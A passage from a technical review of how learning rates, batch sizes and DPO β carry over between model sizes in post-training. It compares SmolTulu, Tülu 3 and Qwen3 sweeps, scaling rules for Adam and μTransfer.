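| Tülu 3 70B | SFT | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 128 | 0.4 | Developers' own experiments |
| SmolTulu 1.7B, high ratio | DPO | $8\times10^{-7}$ | 12 | 17 | Hypothesis, with little tuning |
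| SmolTulu 1.7B, low ratio | DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 32 | 4 | Same rate as Tülu 3 8B |
| Original DPO models, up to 6B | DPO | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 64 | 4 | Default setting |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 128 | 1 | Developers' own experiments |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 128 | 0.4 | Developers' own experiments |

Few of these values come from tuning on a small model. Alrashed ran a grid search on a much smaller model to guide SFT at 1.7 billion parameters, but lacked the compute to try many DPO settings. Only Mahadik and colleagues ran the same SFT sweep on small and large models, and they varied just the learning rate.

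Alrashed notes that the ratio of learning rate to batch size falls as models grow. That trend comes from two sizes of Tülu 3, which share a batch size, and from the settings Alrashed picked for the small model. The other rows show no such clear pattern. Pareja and colleagues' best learning rates for Granite 7B and Mistral 7B differ by a factor of 20, though both models are the same size. At 8 billion parameters and a batch size of 128, Tülu 3's SFT rate is a sixth of the one Mahadik and colleagues used. The rate that Lambert gives for OLMo 2, $1\times10^{-5}$, lies between them. Since recipes for models of the same size differ this much, a different value at 1.7 billion parameters may have nothing to do with size.

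### The SmolTulu experiments

Alrashed first ran SFT on the 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 with a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, and scored the resulting models on four benchmarks. Higher ratios of learning rate to batch size worked better on ARC, a set of science questions, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Lower ratios worked better on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on IFEval, which measures how well answers follow instructions about format. Alrashed concluded that high ratios help reasoning and low ratios help pattern recognition.

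Only half of this pattern held at 1.7 billion parameters. GSM8K scores were still better with the higher ratio and HellaSwag scores with the lower one, but the results for ARC and IFEval reversed. Alrashed suggests that the larger model has enough capacity to escape some of the trade-offs that constrain the smaller one. The grid pointed to the wrong ratio for two of the four benchmarks, so settings may fail to transfer up from a tiny model as well as down from a large one.

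Alrashed trained two variants of SmolTulu, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on Tülu 3's SFT data, with learning rates 29 times apart. He then trained each variant with one pass of DPO over the preference pairs built for Tülu 3 8B. The variant with the higher ratio of learning rate to batch size used a DPO learning rate of $8\times10^{-7}$ and a batch size of 12. Tülu 3 8B used $5\times10^{-7}$ and 128, so this variant's ratio was about 17 times higher. Alrashed reasoned that a small model may need a larger update from each pair to learn from it. The low-ratio variant kept Tülu 3 8B's learning rate but used a batch size of 32. Both variants used the same β and a form of DPO that divides each answer's log probability by its length.

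| Benchmark | High ratio, after SFT | High ratio, after DPO | Low ratio, after SFT | Low ratio, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.0 | 67.7 | 47.8 | 56.6 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 | 51.6 | 42.8 | 44.7 |
| ARC | 51.0 | 51.5 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 61.1 | 67.5 | 64.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 72.7 | 72.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 17.6 | 17.4 | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 34.7 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 34.2 |
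| Average | 49.6 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 50.3 |

After SFT, the high-ratio model already led by 13.2 points on IFEval and 6.2 on GSM8K, so its leads of 11.1 and 6.9 points after DPO are not good evidence for a high ratio in DPO. On IFEval, DPO added 6.7 points to the high-ratio model's score and 8.8 to the low-ratio model's. It raised the average across the seven benchmarks by 1.1 points at the high ratio and 1.4 at the low ratio.

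GSM8K scores improved more at the high ratio, by 2.6 points against 1.9. But GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so each score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a 0.7-point difference between two gains is too small to show that the high ratio is better. The results don't show that the low ratio is better for DPO either, because the low-ratio model had more room to improve on IFEval. A fair test would run both DPO settings from the same SFT checkpoint. Alrashed acknowledges that the starting checkpoint may matter and that a full answer would need many more runs. Alrashed also got better reward models with a higher ratio, but reward modelling is a different training task from DPO.

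The SFT results on IFEval and GSM8K are harder to dismiss as noise, but after SFT the high-ratio model was 4.6 points behind on ARC, 6.0 on HellaSwag and 4.2 on PIQA. Because the two learning rates are so far apart, neither variant is necessarily close to the best setting. A rate between them, such as $2\times10^{-5}$, might have beaten both.

SmolTulu provides clearer evidence on whether DPO works at all at this size. DPO with Tülu 3 8B's learning rate and a smaller batch brought the low-ratio model level with Hugging Face's instruction-tuned SmolLM2, which scored 56.7 on IFEval. The high-ratio model scored 11 points higher.

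### What the ratio measures

Alrashed offers two reasons why a high ratio of learning rate to batch size might help. Noisier updates may lead the model to flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights change the loss less and performance on new tasks may be better. Alternatively, the small model may need to learn more from each pair. Comparing ratios over a single pass can't distinguish between these explanations.

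To see why, let $N$ be the number of pairs, $B$ the batch size and $\eta$ the learning rate, so that one pass contains $N/B$ updates. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method, each update changes the weights by $\eta$ times the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the loss. The method estimates the gradient from the $B$ pairs in the batch. Suppose that the true gradient $g$ stays roughly constant and that individual pairs deviate from it with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging over a batch reduces the deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$. Over the whole pass, the steady and random parts of the movement have these sizes:

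$$\text{steady} = \frac{N}{B}\,\eta\, g = N\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,g, \qquad \text{random} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{B}}\;\eta\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{B}} = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,\sigma$$

The learning rate and batch size enter both expressions only as $\eta/B$, so raising this ratio increases both the noise and the amount of training. This also explains the linear scaling rule, because changing the learning rate in proportion to the batch size leaves both unchanged.

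Separating the two explanations would require varying the number of passes through the data, and Alrashed's DPO runs all lasted one pass. Compared with one pass, four passes at a quarter of the ratio of learning rate to batch size give the same steady movement but half the random movement. If a high ratio helps only because the model trains further, the longer run should do just as well.

The calculation changes for Adam, a widely used optimiser for language models, because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. When noise dominates, that size is about $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$, so the division multiplies each update by $\sqrt{B}/\sigma$. The steady part becomes $N(\eta/\sqrt{B})\,g/\sigma$ and the random part $\sqrt{N}\,\eta/\sqrt{B}$. Both stay constant if the learning rate scales with the square root of the batch size. If the batch is so large that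 noise is negligible, each update moves a weight by about $\eta$ whatever the batch size, and the total movement again depends on $\eta/B$.

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu et al., 2022) derives the square-root rule more rigorously for Adam and a related optimiser, RMSprop, and supports it with experiments on vision and language tasks. The full rule also adjusts the coefficients of Adam's running averages and a small constant in its denominator, so rescaling only the learning rate applies just part of the rule.

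Under the square-root rule, Tülu 3 8B's DPO rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ at a batch size of 128 corresponds to

$$5\times10^{-7}\times\sqrt{12/128} \approx 1.5\times10^{-7}$$

at a batch size of 12. SmolTulu's $8\times10^{-7}$ is about 5 times that, so the 17-fold difference shrinks to 5-fold. For SFT, the 288-fold difference shrinks to 72-fold. The low-ratio SFT setting comes out only 1.2 times higher than Tülu 3 8B's, which makes it nearly a direct translation of the large model's recipe. The SFT comparison was therefore between roughly Tülu 3's own settings and far more aggressive ones.

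Alrashed doesn't name the optimiser used for SmolTulu, so these figures assume it was Adam or something like it. That is a reasonable guess because Pareja and colleagues used Adam, and Mahadik and colleagues used AdamW, a common variant.

The square-root rule is only approximate. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) tested grids of 216 and 648 scaling rules in two training settings and found none that was best in both. The rules derived from theory also conflicted with one another. In earlier language-model experiments that the paper cites, the best learning rate for AdamW grew roughly with the square root of the batch size when the number of training tokens was fixed. The rule is therefore a sensible first guess, but a developer should still test learning rates above and below the one it gives.

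### Evidence for larger batches

Pareja and colleagues found that SFT worked best with large batches and low learning rates, nearly the opposite of Alrashed's conclusion. They trained Granite 7B on 825,487 examples covering instructions, factual knowledge and complex skills. The table below gives the best MT-Bench score for each batch size and the amount of training needed to reach it. All runs shown used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$.

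| Batch size | Best MT-Bench score | Passes over the data | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.41 | 2.2 | 14,058 |
| 3,840 | 6.77 | 5.3 | 1,144 |
| 7,680 | 6.83 | 10.4 | 1,118 |

Pareja and colleagues write that they ran each experiment for about the same number of updates. That fits the two larger batches, but the run with the smallest batch reached its peak after 12 times as many updates and made fewer passes over the data. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of noise with differences in the number of updates and the amount of data.

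One proposed explanation for the benefit of large batches is that they keep the model close to its pretrained weights, so it forgets less. Having fewer updates could produce the same effect. Adam's updates are similar in size at a given learning rate, so the small batch's 14,058 updates can move the model much further from those weights than the large batch's 1,144. If moving further causes the forgetting, a lower learning rate might have helped the small batch too.

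Their experiments on Mistral 7B are a partial check because they include a much lower learning rate. At $1\times10^{-6}$, a batch size of 3,840 did better than 128 on MT-Bench, but larger batches were no better than small ones across a set of harder static benchmarks.

With Granite 7B and a batch size of 3,840, raising the learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $1\times10^{-4}$ lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.76 to 6.47 and GSM8K accuracy from 38% to 30%. For both Granite and Mistral, the best rate was the lowest in the sweep, so an even lower one might have done better. Training loss would have been a poor basis for choosing the rate, because the best rate had the highest loss throughout the Granite sweep.

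The learning rate schedule mattered less. Runs with 0, 25 and 100 warm-up updates finished with similar scores. The run with a decaying learning rate scored 6.68 on MT-Bench and the run with a constant rate scored 6.76, though the decaying run reached its best score with fewer than half as many examples. A developer who can run only a few experiments can leave these settings alone and tune the learning rate first, at least for SFT with large batches.

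There is less evidence for models below 4 billion parameters. On Llama 3.2 3B, Pareja and colleagues compared their own recipe, which used batches of about 4,000, with one from an earlier version of Tülu, which used batches of 128. The large-batch model scored 57% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the small-batch model scored 55%. On GSM8K they scored 51% and 49%, and their MT-Bench scores were almost equal, at 5.00 and 4.97. The large-batch model needed 3.7 times as many examples to reach its best MT-Bench score. The recipes also differed in their schedules and training length, and each result comes from a single random seed. Pareja and colleagues did not test LoRA, so the learning rates may not apply to it.

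### Why the two studies disagree

Model size could explain the disagreement if something changes between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. Neither study tested a model in the other's size range, so their results can't rule this out. But Pareja and colleagues found that larger batches generally worked better at both 3 and 7 billion parameters, so their results don't suggest a reversal just below 3 billion.

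The choice of data is a less likely cause. Alrashed used Tülu 3's SFT data, and Pareja and colleagues repeated their comparison on data from its predecessor, Tülu 2. On that data, Granite 7B did better with a batch size of 3,840 than with 128 on four of five benchmarks, including GSM8K.

Training length is a more plausible explanation. In Pareja and colleagues' runs, small batches learned more from the first examples but levelled off sooner, and large batches overtook them with further training. Higher learning rates also learned faster at first. A high ratio of learning rate to batch size would therefore look better in a short run than in a long one. Alrashed doesn't give the number of SFT passes, so we can't tell whether SmolTulu's low-ratio variant stopped too early.

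The studies also tried very different settings. Pareja and colleagues' highest ratio of learning rate to batch size, from a rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 128, is only 2.4 times SmolTulu's low SFT ratio. SmolTulu's high SFT ratio is 48 times Pareja and colleagues' highest, so they never tested anything like the setting Alrashed favours for instruction-following.

Some results from the two studies agree. The high-ratio SmolTulu did worse on ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, which test knowledge and common sense that a model acquires mostly in pretraining. Pareja and colleagues would expect such losses when a model moves too far from its pretrained weights. SmolTulu's largest gain was on IFEval, which Pareja and colleagues did not include in their learning-rate sweep. The studies still disagree on GSM8K, where scores rose with a higher ratio for SmolTulu but fell with a higher learning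 rate in the sweep.

### The same SFT sweep at five sizes

Neither study compared the same settings on small and large models. Mahadik and colleagues made that comparison for SFT, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried learning rates of $1\times10^{-6}$, $1\times10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$, $5\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-4}$. For SFT, they made two passes over 1.94 million examples with a batch size of 128, or about 30,400 updates.

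No moderate learning rate was best at every model size, and the ranking of rates also differed between chat and static benchmarks. The highest rate consistently performed poorly, especially on chat benchmarks. All five models were trained at $3\times10^{-5}$ because it lay in a stable range.

This sweep gives no sign that the SFT learning rate should rise steadily as models shrink. A moderate rate from a larger model is a reasonable starting point for a smaller one, at least within the Qwen3 family. Mahadik and colleagues standardised the scores separately for each size, so the sweep doesn't show whether a poor learning rate hurts small models more. They also scored the models before DPO, and the rate that gives the best SFT model may not give the best starting point for preference training. Their DPO grid showed a stronger dependence on size, so the case for reusing a larger model's rate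 applies only to SFT.

SmolTulu's learning rates can be roughly compared with those in the sweep by adjusting for batch size. Under the square-root rule, its high SFT rate of $9\times10^{-5}$ at a batch size of 8 corresponds to $3.6\times10^{-4}$ at 128, close to the rate that did badly on Qwen3. Under the linear rule it corresponds to $1.4\times10^{-3}$, well above it. The models and data differ, so this comparison is loose, but it fits the high-ratio model's losses on HellaSwag and PIQA. The low SFT rate corresponds to between $6\times10^{-6}$ and $1.2\times10^{-5}$. Alrashed's two variants therefore lie on either side of the rate that Mahadik and colleagues used.

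### Matching the batch to the number of pairs

The right batch size also depends on how many pairs are available. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, searched batch sizes from 32 to 256 for several preference-training methods, on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best batch size grew with the dataset:

| Preference examples | Best batch size | Updates in one pass |
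|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 32 | 156 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 313 |
| 20,000 | 64 | 313 |
| 60,000 | 128 | 469 |

The largest dataset is 12 times the size of the smallest, but the number of updates only triples. This suggests that a run needs a few hundred updates, whatever the batch size. With 5,000 pairs, a batch size of 128 would give only 39 updates per pass.

The exact values are uncertain. Saeidi and colleagues list different batch sizes among the final settings for their own method: 128 for 20,000 examples and 64 for 40,000. That method also worked best with a batch size of 256 on 60,000 examples, which gives 234 updates. They trained no model below 7 billion parameters, though model size does not affect how the number of updates is calculated.

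Gradient accumulation allows training with batches too large to fit in memory. The training program processes a few examples at a time, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights only after a full batch. Pareja and colleagues confirmed that accumulating gradients on one machine gave results equivalent to spreading the batch over several machines. A developer with a single graphics card can therefore keep a published batch size of 128 and use the available runs to test learning rates.

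If the dataset is too small for a batch size of 128, using a scaling rule to set the learning rate for a smaller batch may be misleading. For a batch size of 32, the square-root rule would lower a rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ to $2.5\times10^{-7}$, and the linear rule would lower it to $1.25\times10^{-7}$. Both rules assume that the number of pairs stays the same. With fewer pairs, the model already gets less training, and a lower rate would reduce it further. For their own method, Saeidi and colleagues kept the rate at $5\times10^{-7}$ for every dataset from 5,000 to 40,000 examples, with batch sizes from 32 to 128. With only a few thousand pairs, it therefore makes sense to reduce the batch size first and try the published learning rate unchanged.

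## Whether tuned DPO settings carry over between model sizes

Mahadik and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether DPO settings tuned at one model size work at another. When they averaged all their benchmarks, the best DPO learning rate for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 20 times the best rate for the 14-billion-parameter one. For SFT, by contrast, Qwen3 models of very different sizes could share a moderate learning rate.

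### The same DPO grid at five sizes

The team started from its SFT models at the same five Qwen3 sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and trained each on 258,622 preference pairs from Dolci, the open post-training data for Olmo 3. Every run made one pass over the data with a batch size of 128, or about 2,030 updates. The team tried the same nine settings on all five models, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and $4\times10^{-6}$ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. It then extended the grid towards the most promising learning rates at each size. The two smallest models got one extra setting, $8\times10^{-6}$ with β = 0.01, and the others got six to nine extra settings.

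Mahadik and colleagues used scores from eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which a judge model compares open-ended answers, and seven are static benchmarks with fixed answers or checks. As in the SFT sweep, they standardised the scores within each model size, here as the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and then took the mean.

At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst DPO settings produced models 295 points apart on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head wins, so the best model would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, but the worst settings left the model below the SFT model.

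The team also ran the nine shared settings on three Llama models. The table gives the best learning rate, in units of $10^{-6}$, followed by the best β. An upward arrow means that the best rate was the highest tested on that model, and a downward arrow means that it was the lowest.

| Model | All eleven benchmarks | Four chat benchmarks | Seven static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4, β 0.01 | 8 ↑, β 0.01 | 4, β 0.04 |
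| Qwen3 1.7B | 8 ↑, β 0.01 | 4, β 0.02 | 8 ↑, β 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2, β 0.01 | 0.4 ↓, β 0.01 | 2, β 0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1, β 0.01 | 0.4 ↓, β 0.01 | 4 ↑, β 0.01 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4, β 0.01 | 0.4, β 0.01 | 4 ↑, β 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2, β 0.01 | 4 ↑, β 0.01 | 2, β 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 ↑, β 0.01 | 2, β 0.01 | 4 ↑, β 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 ↑, β 0.02 | 1 ↓, β 0.02 | 4 ↑, β 0.02 |

Across all eleven benchmarks together, the best learning rate for Qwen3 doubles between the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, then falls steadily as the models get larger. The evidence for the rise is thin, because the team tried $8\times10^{-6}$ with only one β on these two models, and on chat benchmarks alone the best learning rate falls between them. However, a smooth surface fitted to all the chat scores still puts the peak in the best learning rate at 1.7 billion parameters.

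The fall in the best learning rate at larger sizes is better supported, but only for chat. The best rate for chat drops by a factor of 10 or more between the small and large Qwen3 models, and it halves at each step up in size for Llama. On the static benchmarks, the best rate doesn't fall in either family, and it is the same at 14 billion parameters as at 0.6 billion. A developer who mainly wants a model to keep its maths and factual knowledge therefore has less reason to expect the best rate to depend on size.

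Many of these winning settings are also at the edge of the range the team tested, so the best values could lie outside it. Seven of the fifteen Qwen3 winners used the highest or lowest learning rate tested, and twelve used the lowest β. The winner also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Mahadik and colleagues resampled the eleven benchmarks at random, the overall winner on the shared grid changed in 29% to 52% of draws, depending on the model size.

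In an earlier search, the same team ran 20 trials per model size over a continuous range of rates. They selected rates by validation loss, which proved a poor guide to benchmark scores. The selected rate again peaked at 1.7 billion parameters and was 10.7 times lower at 14 billion. However, the rates selected at these two sizes were roughly 6 to 11 times those in the table, so this search is better evidence for the trend than for any particular value.

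### Why the rankings reverse

A developer who reuses a larger model's setting needs the settings to rank in a similar order at both sizes. Mahadik and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the number of places that setting $i$ moves between two rankings of nine settings, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{9\,(9^2-1)} = 1-\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{120}$$

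On chat benchmarks, the rankings of DPO settings for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.70, which means a typical setting moved about two places. Correlations among the 4-, 8- and 14-billion models ranged from 0.48 to 0.82. All six correlations between the two groups were negative, from −0.72 to −0.13. Rankings therefore changed most between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so a recipe tuned at 8 billion may not suit a 1.7-billion model.

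The shift in the best learning rate could produce the reversal in rankings. The best chat rates for the two small models were $4\times10^{-6}$ and above, at or beyond the top of the shared grid. For the three larger models, the best rate was $4\times10^{-7}$, below the bottom of the grid. Within the grid, a small model would therefore tend to improve as the rate rises and a large one would tend to get worse, so their rankings would be reversed. The negative correlations mostly reflect this same shift and should not count as separate evidence for it.

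The correlation is also noisy with only nine settings. Two unrelated rankings of nine items have a correlation between about −0.7 and 0.7 roughly 95% of the time, and neighbouring settings tend to score alike, which widens that range. The consistent sign across the two groups is more convincing than any single correlation.

Differences in training software might explain part of the break. For the two small models, each graphics card held a full copy of the model. The team trained the three larger ones with DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, which divides the model between cards. All runs used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. DeepSpeed normally accumulates updates in a 32-bit master copy of the weights. The set-up used for the small models has 32-bit weights only if the developer loads the model in 32-bit format, and Mahadik and colleagues don't report whether they did.

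*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) shows why this could matter. Without a higher-precision master copy of the weights, any update too small to round to the next 16-bit value is lost. A weight of 0.02 has to change by about $6\times10^{-5}$ to register, but a typical Adam update at a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ is 15 times smaller. Only weights much closer to zero would change. Small models trained this way would need higher learning rates, as the small Qwen3 models did.

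Software can't be the whole explanation, because the best overall learning rate fell fivefold from 4 to 14 billion parameters with ZeRO-3 used throughout. The best learning rate for chat also halved between the two smaller Llama models, which shared a set-up. Still, anyone who copies a learning rate should copy the numerical precision too.

### What a bad transfer costs

A ranking gives every place equal weight, but a developer only uses one setting. Transfer regret measures the loss from that choice. Let $Z_{\text{used}}$ be the target model's combined score with the borrowed setting, and $Z_{\text{best}}$ and $Z_{\text{worst}}$ its best and worst scores on the shared grid. Then

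$$\text{regret} = \frac{Z_{\text{best}} - Z_{\text{used}}}{Z_{\text{best}} - Z_{\text{worst}}}$$

Suppose someone tunes DPO on Qwen3-1.7B and reuses the result at 4 billion parameters. Across all eleven benchmarks, the best setting in the shared grid at 1.7 billion is a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ with β = 0.01. (The overall winner in the table, $8\times10^{-6}$, is outside that grid.) At 4 billion, the $4\times10^{-6}$ setting has a regret of 0.997, where 0 is the best score and 1 is the worst. Picking one of the nine shared settings at random would very probably have worked better.

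The best shared setting at 4 billion parameters is $2\times10^{-6}$ with the same β, so doubling the learning rate was enough to go from the best of nine settings almost to the worst. The resulting setting is also the most aggressive in the grid, combining the highest learning rate with the weakest constraint to stay close to the reference model.

Yet the same setting did fairly well at 8 billion parameters, with a regret of 0.287. This is partly because it was the best setting at that size on static benchmarks, which make up seven of the eleven. Chance may also have played a part. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with only one random seed, so it is unclear how much scores vary between runs. A few repeat runs at 4 billion would show whether the sharp drop there is real.

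Regret also depends on the direction of transfer. The 4-billion model's setting had a regret of 0.784 at 14 billion, while the 14-billion model's setting had a regret of 0.251 at 4 billion. The 8-billion model's setting had a regret of only 0.028 at 4 billion. These last two figures seem inconsistent, because Mahadik and colleagues list the same shared-grid winner for the 8- and 14-billion models, so the two regrets should be equal. They may have standardised the scores over different sets of runs. On either figure, the larger models' setting was much better than a typical choice for the 4-billion model.

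Carrying settings down to even smaller models is riskier. On all eleven benchmarks, the correlations between the two small models and the three larger ones ranged from −0.78 to −0.25, so settings that work well at 8 billion parameters tend to do badly at 1.7 billion. The correlation between the two small models was 0.93, and the best setting at 0.6 billion was also the best at 1.7 billion.

Even at similar sizes, settings may not carry over between model families. The overall rankings of the nine settings had a correlation of 0.67 between Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 1B, −0.67 between Qwen3 4B and Llama 3B, and −0.40 between the two 8B models. With so few settings, none of these correlations is clearly distinguishable from chance. Qwen3 is also the only family with a full series of sizes, since the Llama models come from two releases and cover only three sizes. It is therefore unknown whether the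 break between 1.7B and 4B exists outside Qwen3.

### Changing the preference data

Developers often keep a published recipe but replace its preference data with their own. To test the effect of this change, Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared settings at all five Qwen3 sizes with 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. The table shows the best shared setting for each dataset, judged on all eleven benchmarks, with learning rates again in units of $10^{-6}$.

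| Qwen3 model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci setting on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback setting on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, β 0.01 | 4, β 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, β 0.01 | 4, β 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, β 0.01 | 4, β 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, β 0.01 | 4, β 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, β 0.01 | 4, β 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other. The two small models' settings transferred far better between datasets. However, on both datasets the small models did best at $4\times10^{-6}$, the highest learning rate in the shared grid. If the grid had included higher rates, their best settings might also have differed between datasets.

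The two datasets differ in length as well as content. At a batch size of 128, one pass over UltraFeedback takes 469 updates, compared with about 2,030 for Dolci. With the batch size fixed, the distance a model moves depends roughly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. For the 8- and 14-billion models, that product is

$$1\times10^{-6}\times 2{,}030 \approx 2.0\times10^{-3} \quad\text{on Dolci}, \qquad 4\times10^{-6}\times 469 \approx 1.9\times10^{-3} \quad\text{on UltraFeedback}$$

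The two are almost equal, so the higher learning rate on UltraFeedback may only make up for a shorter run. That would not explain the change in β, and the best rate for UltraFeedback could be above $4\times10^{-6}$. Running the grid on 60,000 random pairs from Dolci would separate the effect of content from the effect of run length. Until then, a developer with a much smaller dataset than the original recipe's has reason to test higher learning rates, whatever the pairs contain.

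### How the results compare with other studies

SmolTulu seems to support a high learning rate for small models. Qwen3-1.7B had its best overall score at a learning rate of $8\times10^{-6}$ with a batch size of 128, a rate-to-batch-size ratio of $6.3\times10^{-8}$. The ratio in SmolTulu's high-ratio DPO run was almost the same, at $6.7\times10^{-8}$.

The match is only suggestive, since neither rate was shown to be optimal. Alrashed did little DPO tuning, and $8\times10^{-6}$ was the highest rate that Mahadik and colleagues tried at this size. The match also depends on scaling the learning rate linearly with batch size. Under square-root scaling, Alrashed's $8\times10^{-7}$ at a batch size of 12 corresponds to $2.6\times10^{-6}$ at 128, about a third of the Qwen3 value.

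The losses differ as well. Alrashed set β to 5, but his length-normalised loss divides it by the number of tokens in the answer. The effective β is about 0.016 for an answer of 305 tokens, the UltraFeedback average, and 0.1 for one of 50 tokens. The other recipe's β is 0.01, so the two treat long answers similarly but short ones quite differently.

A third result, from *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), adds little. The paper chose a DPO learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for paraphrase detection, but that was the lowest rate in its sweep, and the others did almost as well.

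Even so, the Qwen3 results are a reason for caution when copying a recipe to a smaller model. Tülu 3 8B was trained with a DPO learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, at the same batch size of 128. That is lower than any rate Mahadik and colleagues tried on their two smallest models, and a sixteenth of the best overall rate at 1.7 billion parameters. A developer who applies such a recipe to a model of 1 or 2 billion parameters should include rates about ten times higher in the first test.

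In the same family, the best learning rate for SFT changes much less with model size. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, swept learning rates for Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion. They work at Baseten, which trains models for customers, and used four of its customers' datasets. The best rate for full fine-tuning stayed near $3\times10^{-5}$. They modelled this rate as proportional to $1/n^{p}$, where $n$ is the model's width, the number of values in its internal representation of each token. For Qwen3 they estimated $p$ at 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.75.

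Qwen3-1.7B has a width of 2,048 and Qwen3-14B a width of 5,120. The estimate implies that the best SFT rate falls by a factor of 1.3 between them, or 2 at the top of the interval, compared with 20 for DPO. O'Neill and colleagues chose their rates by validation loss after a single pass over 5,000 examples, so the SFT and DPO factors don't measure quite the same thing. But Mahadik and colleagues used benchmarks in their SFT sweep and also found no steady trend with size. The strong dependence on size seems to be specific to DPO, at least in this family.

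### What μTransfer promises, and why fine-tuning breaks its conditions

In pretraining, developers can deliberately make settings carry over between model sizes, while people who copy DPO recipes hope this will happen by itself. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced μTransfer, a method for finding good settings on a small model and using them unchanged on a much larger one. It does not work with an ordinary set-up, where in one test the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of 10 as the width of a simple network grew from 256 to 8,192. When the researchers copied settings from a small model to the language model BERT without correction, training failed.

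The reason lies in how updates add up. A value inside the network is a sum over the $n$ values in the layer before it, $z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}h_j$. Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, and the signs of these changes tend to line up with the signs of $h_j$. The effects then accumulate instead of cancelling out:

$$|\Delta z_i| \approx \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n} |h_j| \approx \eta\, n\, \bar h$$

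Here $\bar h$ is the average size of $h_j$. At twice the width, the same learning rate changes the network's internal values twice as much. Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, corrects for this by dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by the width. It also rescales the output layer and the attention calculation. The best learning rate then stays nearly constant as the model widens.

Yang and colleagues tuned a version of GPT-3 with 40 million parameters and used its settings to pretrain one with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much computation as pretraining, and the larger model outperformed the original GPT-3 of the same size. The comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the new model also used higher numerical precision and a different form of attention.

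Fine-tuning breaks several of the conditions behind this result. μP's rules assume random starting weights of a prescribed size, while a pretrained model's weights come from a run that the developer usually can't inspect. The method also requires a narrower copy of the target model, but a finished checkpoint has a fixed width, as Chen and colleagues point out. Qwen3-1.7B is a separate model with its own pretraining, not a narrower copy of Qwen3-14B. After SFT, each becomes its own reference model for DPO.

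Yang and colleagues found that settings generally transferred once training lasted at least about 5,000 steps, but the Qwen3 DPO runs lasted only 469 or about 2,030 steps. The researchers also warn that settings may not carry over to different data or tasks, and that the method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets. The method does not transfer settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update. β resembles these settings because it limits how far the model moves to fit the preference pairs.

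Even in pretraining, μP does not always work without adjustments. *u-μP* (2024) reports that the best settings drifted with width in a standard Llama set-up until the researchers changed the normalisation layers and how they applied weight decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) argues that μP's core assumptions fail early in training, and that weight decay keeps learning comparable across widths after that. Mahadik and colleagues used no weight decay in their DPO runs. Even if μP's width correction applied, it would explain only a small part of their result, since it predicts a 2.5-fold fall in the best learning rate from Qwen3-1.7B to 14B.

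Chen and colleagues propose transferring the learning rate within a single checkpoint. A language model is a stack of similar blocks. Their method, TipSweep, tunes the learning rate while training only the last block or last few, then scales it for training all of them. In their tests of SFT and DPO on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the best rate for $k$ trained blocks was proportional to $1/k$ when training kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and to $1/\sqrt{k}$ when updates went directly into bfloat16 weights.

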